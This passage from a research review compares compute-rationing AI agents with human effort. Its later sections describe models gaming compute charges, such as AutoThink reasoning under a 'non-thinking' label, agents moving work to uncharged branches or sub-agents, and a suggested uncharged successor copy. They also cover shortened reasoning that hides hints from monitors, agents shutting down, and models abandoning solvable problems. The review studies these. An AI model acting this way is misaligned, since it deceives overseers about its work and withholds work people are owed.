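$$\frac{0.12}{0.4}=0.3$$

moves on average. Suppose an agent takes a wrong turn at some junction one time in five, and each wrong turn adds two moves. A rollout that always caught the mistake would save 0.4 moves, so the agent should run it. A rollout that caught only half the mistakes would save 0.2 moves, so the agent should just walk.

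After training, about 30% of the agents' steps were rollouts, which took roughly a ninth of their time. The agents collected fewer rewards when the researchers banned rollouts. They also collected fewer when they ran the same number of rollouts at random moments, so they had learned when a rollout was useful as well as how many to run. In another test, the researchers forced agents to run rollouts before a return trip. Each additional rollout shortened the trip, up to at least 15 rollouts. The improvement was much weaker when the network didn't receive the results, so most of it came from the results rather than the extra passes through the network.

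To compare the agents' rollouts with people's thinking time, Jensen and colleagues had to separate thinking from seeing the screen and pressing a key. Each person also played episodes in which the screen showed the best route, and their response times in those episodes gave an estimate of the time taken by everything except planning. The researchers then made each agent follow a person's exact path and recorded how likely it was to run a rollout at each square.

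People and agents both thought more at the start of a return trip and when the goal was further away. The table shows how well different measures predicted a person's thinking time on the way back to a known goal.

| Predictor of human thinking time | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Agent's probability of running a rollout | 0.186 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Agent's probability, with the effect of distance removed | 0.070 |

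All three correlations are well above chance, but they are small. The agents account for about 3% of the variation in thinking times, and for about half a per cent once the effect of distance is removed. Distance to the goal predicts thinking times better, so a simple rule of thinking more when the goal is far away would match people more closely than the trained agents did. Noise in single response times limits how well anything can predict them, but it affects both predictors equally, so it doesn't explain the difference.

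The agents had never seen any data from people, though. They learned only from reward under a time limit, and they came to think in roughly the situations where people do. That makes it plausible that the human pattern is a sensible response to limited time. The agents also matched people, but more weakly (0.098), while players were still searching for the goal. Both thought longer as the search went on and fewer squares could contain it.

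Jensen and colleagues found something similar to rollouts in recordings from three rats. While a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, can fire in the order they would if it were running along a path. The rat's next step matched the first step of these "replays" 62% of the time when the replay reached the goal, and about 40% of the time when it didn't. But the rats did not pause longer when the goal was further away. They had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so thinking took little time away from collecting rewards and they had little reason to ration it.

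### Choosing what to think about

An agent in the maze could decide whether to think but not what to think about. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make both choices and penalized them for each "mental action".

Their simplest task copies experiments in which an eye tracker followed people's gaze as they chose between two or three snacks. A mental action gives the agent a noisy reading of one snack's value. Another reading of the same snack subtracts 0.005 from the reward, and a reading of a different snack subtracts 0.12. The standard deviation is 4.33 for the true values and 7 for the noise. An agent that weighs the evidence correctly should therefore move its estimate 28% of the way towards the first reading of a snack, and 22% of the way towards the second. Each further reading of a snack moves the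 estimate less, which is a reason to attend to snacks the agent has looked at less.

With three snacks, people at first looked at the worst one about as often as chance would predict, then increasingly ignored it. After 12 million training episodes, the agents did the same. This fits the value of computation, because another look at the snack in third place will rarely change the choice.

In a planning task, people had 15 seconds to find and click a path through a branching diagram with 11 points, each worth between −8 and 8. A point's value appeared only while the person was looking at it. The agents lost 0.24 of reward for each query, which revealed a point's value and its neighbours. People and agents both concentrated on points near the start and preferred to extend paths that had gone well so far. They also returned to points they had already checked, which a search program with a perfect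 memory would not need to do.

However, only people looked back more often than chance at the point that led to the one they had just viewed. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were retracing their steps, which the agents could more often avoid. Some of the similarity also comes from the rules, because the agents could not query a point until they had queried the one leading to it and so had to work forwards from the start.

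The penalty in these tasks applies to looking as well as thinking. Chen and colleagues treat gaze mainly as a sign of what a person is thinking about, because people recognise a familiar snack far faster than they choose one, and their gaze follows similar patterns when the snacks are no longer visible. This argument is weaker for the planning task, where the display hid each value until someone looked at it, and the researchers acknowledge that gathering information plays a substantial role there. The agents' queries also resemble looking more than a rollout in the maze does, because each query brings in a value from outside the network.

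In another of their tasks, which had no display, people memorised a loop of nine objects, then judged offers by stepping round the loop in their heads and adding up points until they reached an object with a stop feature. Brain recordings suggested that they did this one object at a time. Each query reduced the agents' reward by 0.02, and they asked for the next object in the loop 97% of the time. But the researchers taught the agents part of this pattern directly, by also penalising queries about objects off the path during the first quarter of training.

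### Where people depart from the best plan

Neither comparison shows how close people come to the best possible strategy. A game called Mouselab-MDP makes that easier to measure. As *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (2022) explains, the player sees a map of routes on which every location hides a gain or a loss, and pays a fee to click on a location and reveal its value. In another version, each click causes a three-second wait instead of a fee. Choosing what to click and when to stop is a metalevel decision process. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022) solves such processes to find strategies to teach people.

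People ration thought fairly well without being taught. In one version with the three-second wait, every location was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points and a route had three moves. Players earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the best strategy would with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. They clicked on the route that looked best so far 81.5% of the time. The best strategy does so between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click, and random clicking does so 52% of the time.

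Players who clicked less also kept more closely to the leading route. The best strategy changes in the same way as the penalty for each click rises. When the penalty is high, the player needs to decide quickly, and looking further along the leading route is most likely to settle the choice. When it is low, it makes sense to hold out for an exceptional route, and exploring a new one may offer a better chance of finding it. The agents trained by Chen and colleagues also shifted toward the leading route when the researchers raised the penalty for each query.

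However, people did not decide when to stop in quite the same way as the best strategy. A player should decide mainly by how far the best route is ahead of the second best. The size of that lead affected people's decisions only about a third as strongly as it affected the best strategy. People also preferred to plan forwards. When they could click anywhere and large values were equally likely everywhere, 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a location they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy. This barely lowered their scores, since a player who only plans forwards can score almost as well. But when the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, people most often clicked on an end first.

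In all of this, players are rationing *information*. By clicking, they learn something they couldn't work out by thinking, and the game has no penalty for thinking between clicks. Someone could follow the best clicking strategy and still think far too long about each click.

### How much thought

In the maze, people thought for about 50 milliseconds longer per move than the agents. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people may represent the wrapped edges differently, that the agents may have better reflexes, or that the difference may result from the durations the researchers chose for the agents' actions and rollouts. This last possibility makes the amount of thinking hard to interpret. If the researchers had set a rollout at 60 milliseconds instead of 120, it would have needed to save only 0.15 moves to be worthwhile, and the agents would probably have run more rollouts.

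Chen and colleagues had even more freedom. In the snack task, the penalty for a reading of a different snack was 24 times the penalty for another reading of the same one. In two similar tasks based on experiments with macaques, the ratios were about 1.4 and 31. The researchers chose the lower ratio to capture the monkeys' faster responses and more rapid switching between options. They also adjusted a training setting to make the agents' choices roughly as noisy as the behaviour or brain recordings being modelled. These are reasonable ways to model behaviour already seen in people or monkeys. But the penalties then reflect the data, so a match in how long an agent deliberates, or how often it switches, is weak evidence that it rations thought as people do.

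Orenstein and colleagues compare their Atari agent's decision rate with the rate at which people act in StarCraft II. The agent, Compute DQN, chooses how long to hold each action and averaged 3.6 decisions a second, or 216 a minute, while ordinary DQN makes 720 a minute. StarCraft II professionals average about 174 actions a minute, according to work on the StarCraft program AlphaStar. The researchers suggest that Compute DQN is learning a rate similar to the one people learn, although they had no figures for people playing Atari.

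This comparison deserves very little weight. A StarCraft player commands many units with a mouse and keyboard, while an Atari player holds a single joystick. The comparison also counts decisions for Compute DQN but actions for StarCraft players. Compute DQN's choice to keep holding the joystick to the left counts as a decision, but a StarCraft player who chooses to leave an army where it is takes no action, and a single decision to attack may take several clicks. People can also think between actions, whereas Compute DQN doesn't run its network while it holds an action.

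The agent's options make a rate near 174 a minute likely anyway. Compute DQN can hold an action for 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, and each step lasts a twelfth of a second. Choosing among these durations at random would give an average of 3.75 steps per action, or 192 decisions a minute, which is closer to the StarCraft professionals' rate than the trained agent's average of 216. That average also combines very different games, and it would change if the researchers changed the penalty for computation. Researchers could usefully record people playing the same Atari games and check whether they change what they are doing at the moments when the agent makes new decisions.

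### What thinking costs a person

*Wagers for work* (2024) notes that demanding mental work can feel unpleasant, more so for some people than others, and that people often avoid it even when it would benefit them. Psychologists estimate the strength of this aversion from people's choices, by finding out how much they must pay someone to do a harder task or which of two equally paid tasks the person picks. The designer of an agent instead sets the penalty for computation first and then observes what the agent does.

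Why mental effort has a cost for people remains unsettled. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) lists limits on mental resources, the use of energy or a build-up of by-products, and opportunity costs as possible explanations. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (2015) adds the leisure a person gives up.

People would most resemble a battery-powered robot if they rationed thought to save energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* (2024) reports that some researchers argue mental effort uses hardly any energy beyond what the brain needs anyway, because blood sugar stays stable during mental tasks. But the paper also cites a large body of opposing evidence. Mental tasks lower glucose in particular parts of animals' brains, and scans of people show local signs of higher energy use. These findings are compatible if hard thought raises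 consumption in a few regions without adding much to the brain's total.

Even when thinking uses more energy, that may not explain why it feels hard. Critics of the energy account point out that seeing uses a lot of energy but doesn't feel effortful. In reply, *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* (2018) cites evidence that strong visual stimulation lowers glucose in the visual part of the brain, even though seeing may not feel effortful. This supports the claim that mental work uses energy, but it also suggests that the feeling of effort is a poor measure of how much energy is used.

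If the brain's total energy use does change little, a person who stops thinking about a problem saves almost no energy but can think about something else instead. In this respect people are closer to a fixed-budget agent than to Compute DQN.

The theory of ego depletion treated self-control as a limited store, much like a compute budget, that each demanding task draws down. Some versions identified the store with glucose. But when many laboratories jointly repeated standard experiments on the theory, they found effects close to zero. People do get tired of hard mental work and worse at it. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* explains both the unpleasant feeling and the decline without a store that runs down. It proposes that both depend on how the mind represents the costs and benefits of the task, including what the person gives up by continuing. Fatigue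 would then be something like a growing sense that one's mind could be better used on something else.

*The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort* (Otto and Daw, 2019) tested whether people put in less effort when time is worth more. In the first experiment, 32 people judged which of two squares contained more dots. Each had 20 minutes to complete as many trials as possible, and the reward for a correct answer drifted between about 5 and 95 cents. When recent rewards had been high, people answered faster and made more mistakes. The reward for the current trial had no significant effect.

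Opportunity cost predicts an effect in this direction, but the time saved seems too small to justify the lost accuracy. When the average reward rate rose by one standard deviation, responses became about 4 milliseconds faster, in trials that began 5.5 seconds apart. Accuracy fell from about 65% to 61%. People therefore saved less than a thousandth of their time and lost about a twentieth of their correct answers. Someone who was only trying to earn as much as possible would not do this. The behavior makes sense only if saving effort is worth something in itself, or if the response is automatic.

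Otto and Daw tentatively favour an automatic response, partly because of two further experiments. In one, people had to respond to a circle's colour and ignore its position. High average rewards lowered accuracy on the harder trials even when responses were equally fast. In the other, people switched between judging a square's colour and its pattern. High average rewards again led to more mistakes, even though taking longer did not improve accuracy in this task. Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022) also report more errors when the average reward rate is high, in *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control*.

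People can also respond to incentives in a way that looks much more like calculation. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021), participants worked at their own pace. Larger rewards for correct answers made them faster without making them less accurate, so they earned more. Larger penalties for mistakes made them slower and more accurate. A person trying to earn as much as possible per unit of time should make both changes.

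The maze agents also face an opportunity cost of time, so they resemble people more than agents with a fixed compute penalty do. But every return to the goal earned the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would react if rewards rose or fell. According to the break-even calculation, doubling the reward would double both the value of a saved move and the opportunity cost of a rollout, so an agent that calculated correctly should keep running rollouts in the same places. If it ran fewer when rewards were larger, just as people seem to make less effort, that would suggest the same apparent mistake.

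### Practice and instruction

People in the maze experiment could play after reading the instructions and seeing a few examples. They then played 40 ordinary episodes, which took about 13 minutes. Each agent trained on eight million episodes, or about five years of non-stop play. The agents that Chen and colleagues trained on snacks and planning needed 12 and 15 million.

People arrived with a lifetime of experience in finding their way around, whereas the agents had to learn from scratch how the maze worked, how to use a rollout and when to run one. Jensen and colleagues think people may plan in large part because acting well on reflex would require experience of a huge number of situations. A general ability to plan makes up for missing experience, since someone who has just learned the rules of a new place can work out what to do. The agents learned to ration thought in one family of mazes,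 while people seem to have had the skill already.

Orenstein and colleagues write that people gradually need less mental effort as they get better at a task, while agents typically don't become more efficient in their computation. That is true of fixed-budget agents, but not of all agents that can choose how much to compute. The maze agents ran more rollouts early in training and gradually came to rely on acting without them, even though a rollout always took 120 milliseconds. The mazes came from the same random process throughout, so they weren't getting easier. Smaller networks also often ran more rollouts than larger ones, which suggests that agents use rollouts to make up for what they cannot yet do in a single pass. In the Sokoban agents that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, pausing similarly helped less on medium-difficulty levels as training continued.

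Practice can also lead an agent to compute more. Compute DQN made fewer decisions once it had mastered Pong, as people supposedly do, but in Breakout and Asterix its decision rate rose with skill after an early drop. Some of that rise may be due to the games, which speed up for better players, so the rate could rise even if the agent needed fewer decisions in any given position. To separate the effect of practice from that of game speed, researchers would have to compare an early and a late version of the agent in the same positions. Language models can also use more computation as they improve, as the preliminary version of DeepSeek-R1 did when its answers grew longer during training.

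The maze experiment offers only limited support for the claim about people. Participants responded faster and scored higher over the 40 episodes, but some of that improvement could come from getting used to the screen and keys, and the experiment covered only 15 minutes of practice.

A learner might do well to begin with more effort than it will eventually need. In *Dynamic allocation of limited memory resources in reinforcement learning*, Patel, Acerbi and Pouget (2020) trained agents that remember the value of each action only approximately and are penalized more for more precise memories. The penalty is for storage, not computation. In a small grid world, agents that started with precise memories learned faster than those that started with imprecise ones, though all of them ended up with about the same precision. Patel and colleagues compare this to animals, in which more neurons respond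 to a task early in training than later.

The memory penalty also slowed learning. In the grid world, agents with the penalty needed about 1.5 times as many episodes as an agent without it. If the same holds for computation, a designer should keep the compute penalty low while the agent is learning the task and raise it later. Orenstein and colleagues suggest changing the penalty gradually during training as future work, and this might prevent the early drop in decisions that they saw in Breakout.

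## Can an agent avoid the charge without saving computation?

An agent can lower its charge without computing less, because the charge doesn't measure computation directly. It is based on a count of something else, such as decisions, tokens or seconds, and training reduces whatever is counted. Orenstein and colleagues counted decisions instead of time or energy because the number doesn't depend on the hardware and rises with the amount of arithmetic. That works as long as every decision runs the same network. They suggest that future agents might also choose between a larger and a smaller network, but if the charge per decision were the same for both, an agent would have no reason to choose the smaller one.

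Other counts have gaps of their own:

| What the reward counts | Where it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Compute DQN | The size of each decision, and the work of simulating the game |
| Search steps | Dynamic Thinker | The size of the network that runs at each step |
| Reasoning tokens | Length penalties | Reasoning outside the counted text, work done by tools, and the extra work per token when the text is long |
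| Calls to a model | Some language-model agents | The length of each call |
| Seconds | Real-time games | Work on other processors at the same time |

Computation that the charge doesn't count matters only if the agent can shift work to it. Dynamic Thinker runs the same network at every search step and has no tools, so it can lower its charge per move only by searching less.

### More frames from the same number of decisions

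Training Compute DQN increased a computational cost that was not counted, that of running the emulator, the program that simulates the Atari console. DQN used 200 million emulator frames in 40 million decisions. Compute DQN used from 262 million frames in Double Dunk to 1,341 million in Freeway, with an average of about 663 million over the 46 games.

The reward included no charge for these frames. Suppose simulating one frame takes a hundredth as much computation as one decision and the learning that goes with it. DQN's run would then have used as much computation as 42 million decisions, and the Freeway run as much as 53 million, 27% more.

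The agent was not evading the charge, because the researchers fixed the number of decisions per run and nothing the agent did could have made a run shorter. The extra cost also disappears after training. An hour of play has 216,000 frames at any decision rate, and in that hour Compute DQN makes about 13,000 decisions at its average rate, compared with 43,200 for DQN. The extra cost would not arise with a real solar panel either, since it needs no emulator.

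The frames matter more for the comparison of scores, because Compute DQN trained on over three times as many. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that this explains its higher scores, since the games with the largest savings didn't consistently have the largest gains. Their DQN that made four decisions a second is a better check. It closed part of the gap in scores, and if it also trained for 40 million decisions, it trained on 600 million frames, close to Compute DQN's average.

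### Reasoning under another label

Some language models can either write a reasoning section before they answer or skip it. To save tokens, developers have given a larger reward for correct answers that skip it. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined one model, AutoThink. Its training counted an answer as "non-thinking" if it began with the marker that ends the reasoning section. A correct answer earned 2 with that label and 1 without it, while a wrong answer earned −1 with it and 0 without.

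Suppose a model reasons at the same length with or without the label and is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is $3p-1$ with the label and $p$ without it, so the label increases the expected reward whenever $p$ is above one half, even though it saves no tokens.

After its first stage of training, AutoThink reasoned at length even in answers labeled "non-thinking". On AIME 2024, these answers averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9% fewer than the 11,976 in its "thinking" answers.

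Gan and colleagues' remedy is to cap non-thinking answers to each question at twice the average length of the final solutions that the model writes after reasoning. An answer over the cap earns a reward of −2 even if it is correct. With this reward, non-thinking answers on AIME 2024 averaged 995 tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model used about 54% fewer tokens than the original and was about four points more accurate. But only 1.7% of its AIME 2024 answers skipped the reasoning section, so nearly all of the saving there came from shorter reasoning.

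Reasoning can appear in the answer even when there is no charge to avoid. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning section switched off and no length penalty. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" rose from an average of 1.3 to 13 per answer. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. To test how much such gains depend on the return of the model's thinking behaviour, Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, shifted the internal activity of nine trained models back towards its original state. This removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gained.

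A reward for accuracy already encourages the model to reason wherever the format allows, and a charge on the reasoning section alone would encourage it to reason elsewhere in its output. Skipping the section also doesn't reliably save computation. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), skipping it cut tokens by a factor of more than three on theorem-proving problems but made little difference on a programming benchmark. Charging for every token the model writes would keep it from avoiding the charge by moving its reasoning.

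### What shorter reasoning leaves out

When the charge covers every token, a shorter answer does save computation. But people also read the reasoning to find out why a model gave its answer, and a length penalty could make it less useful for this. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three models with four to eight billion parameters. They used three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same question. With three different targets, they tested 15 combinations.

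One test measured whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Other language models saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a similar one, with and without reading its reasoning. If they were right a share $a_{\text{no}}$ of the time without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

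The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. Target lengths shortened one model's reasoning by about 70% and cut its score from 38% to about 21%. In another combination, the reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Most of the losses came from the models answering less consistently, which no explanation could make up for. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others. After training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its answers for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor. Poor training may be part of the cause, as the same model with a target of 3,000 tokens wrote only about 1,400 on a standard mathematics test, and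 its accuracy fell from 92% to 67%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could detect when a hint had changed the answer. When the hint was the user's opinion, the monitor usually could, even if the reasoning had been heavily shortened. It did worse when the hint was a misleading remark about what doctors believe or usually diagnose. With the shortest target, the monitor's score on one model fell from 0.87 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Another model often stopped mentioning the hint, and the monitor classified 40% of its answers as ignoring the hint, up from 6%.

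These models wrote less and so computed less. They did not hide computation to avoid a charge, but their text sometimes left out what had influenced them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not study agents that carry out long tasks, because the models they could train were too weak for the available tests.

### Handing work to sub-agents

An agent that can delegate may be able to move work to where the charge doesn't apply. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that can open a "branch" for part of a task and bring only a summary back to its main thread. Once the main thread exceeded half of its permitted length, most tokens in it incurred a penalty, but tokens in the branches did not.

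| | Web research, before | Web research, after | Software repair, before | Software repair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main thread (tokens) | 12,195 | 7,752 | 47,475 | 8,885 |
| Tool calls | 12.9 | 19.2 | 72.8 | 96.5 |
| Success rate | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

On the hardest research questions, the agent's total output rose from about 100,000 tokens to over 160,000 during training. Someone who measured only the main thread would have concluded that the agent was using less computation.

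Sun and colleagues intended the agent to move its work so that the main thread stayed short. Tool calls also rose in an agent trained without the penalty, though by less, so the penalty did not cause all of the growth.

An agent can also lower a charge on elapsed time without saving computation. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) distinguishes the total number of steps from the number on the critical path, which must happen one after another. Suppose an agent takes 4 steps itself and starts ten sub-agents at once, each of which takes 10 steps. The critical path has 14 steps, but the total is 104. If the agent instead started one sub-agent that did all the delegated work in 12 steps, both figures would be 16. A charge on elapsed time would favour the ten sub-agents, despite their higher total.

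Kimi reports that its K2.5 model's "agent swarm" cut running time by 80%, but running time can fall even when total computation rises. During training, the agent that directs the swarm received bonuses for parallel work and for sub-agents that finished their tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that the developers reduced both bonuses to zero over training so that the agent could not gain reward by starting needless sub-agents.

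Some evidence suggests that agents switch to uncounted work without a designer intending it. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained with a step budget made more app calls per step. But no published experiment seems to have charged an agent for its own tokens, left tools and sub-agents free without encouraging their use, and measured the total computation. It is therefore unknown how readily agents would shift work in that situation.

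### Could a charge protect itself?

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, the forum essay with the ticket machine, suggests that even a badly designed charge on thinking could make agents less likely to get round it. The charge leads an agent to accept the first plan that is good enough. Plans that get round the charge may be rare, so an agent that stops early is less likely to find one.

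The ticket machine allows a rough calculation. At a price of $c$ per plan, the agent accepts a share $\sqrt{2c}$ of the plans it considers. If a share $e$ of all plans evade the charge, and all of these score well enough to accept, the agent ends up with one of them with probability

$$\frac{e}{\sqrt{2c}}.$$

If one plan in a thousand is evasive and the price is 0.02, the probability of finding an evasive plan is 0.5%. With no charge and no limit on search, an agent would find one almost every time. But no price can bring the probability below $e$, and $e$ may be large, because a capable agent looks where high scores are likely instead of picking plans at random, and escaping the charge raises the score.

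The essay itself points out that small risks accumulate. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of escaping at each decision, it has a 39% chance of escaping within 100 decisions and 99% within 1,000. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 decisions would require a chance of about one in 100,000 per decision.

Fully escaping the charge also removes its protection, because the agent goes back to searching for the best plan it can find. Partial escape can have a similar effect in stages. If the agent finds a way to cut its effective charge from 0.02 to 0.0002, it becomes ten times as selective, and its chance of choosing an evasive plan at the next decision rises from 0.5% to 5%. The author warns that behaviour could therefore change sharply.

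The essay's main example of avoiding the charge is delegation. A commenter added that an agent charged only for its own thinking has no reason to limit a successor's, so it might build a copy of itself without the charge. A designer could charge for all the computation that results from the agent's actions, but that might include the thinking of every person it affects. The author thought such a charge would be very difficult to specify and claimed only that an imperfect one might still help.

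A general charge on computation also favours plans that are simple to execute. To prevent this, the author suggests building systems in which every plan takes about the same computation to execute, though simple plans would still be easier to think about. If the charge covers only deliberation, an agent could avoid it by deliberating in a part of the process that isn't labelled as deliberation, much as AutoThink reasoned in the part of its output meant for the answer.

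AutoThink also shows a limit of the argument. Its loophole came from training, which sampled many answers and reinforced those that scored well. The charge applied to the model's answers but not to the training program's search, so nothing made that search stop at a good-enough result. It therefore seems plausible that the charge protects itself against evasive plans that a trained agent might think up, but not against loopholes already found during training. The essay leaves open how computation during training affects its argument.

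### Switching off and giving up

The essay also predicts that an agent under a charge may sometimes do best to switch itself off. Its example is an agent that is given a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can revise its answers. Once the agent is confident of its answers, further checking would lower its net reward. If the puzzles are too hard or the charge is too high, the best amount of computation is zero, and the agent should give up as soon as it realises this.

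Stopping is efficient if the charge matches what the computation is worth, the reward covers everything the owner wants, and the agent judges its prospects correctly. A solar-panel controller that shuts down at dusk and wakes at dawn meets all three conditions. Stopping is inefficient when an agent gives up on a hard problem because the charge was set too high, or cuts back before it has learned to use computation well.

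Discounting can lead an agent to switch off when it shouldn't, even if computation is charged at the right rate. Suppose a solar panel's controller decides once a second with $\gamma=0.99$ and cannot restart itself. Over a ten-hour night, $\gamma^{36000}$ is practically zero, so tomorrow's sunlight adds practically nothing to its discounted reward. The controller would maximise that reward by shutting down for good to save a joule this evening, and the panel would no longer follow the sun.

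Neither Compute DQN nor Dynamic Thinker could switch itself off, so their results don't test this prediction. The closest evidence comes from language models that learned to refuse or abandon problems, including some they could probably have solved.
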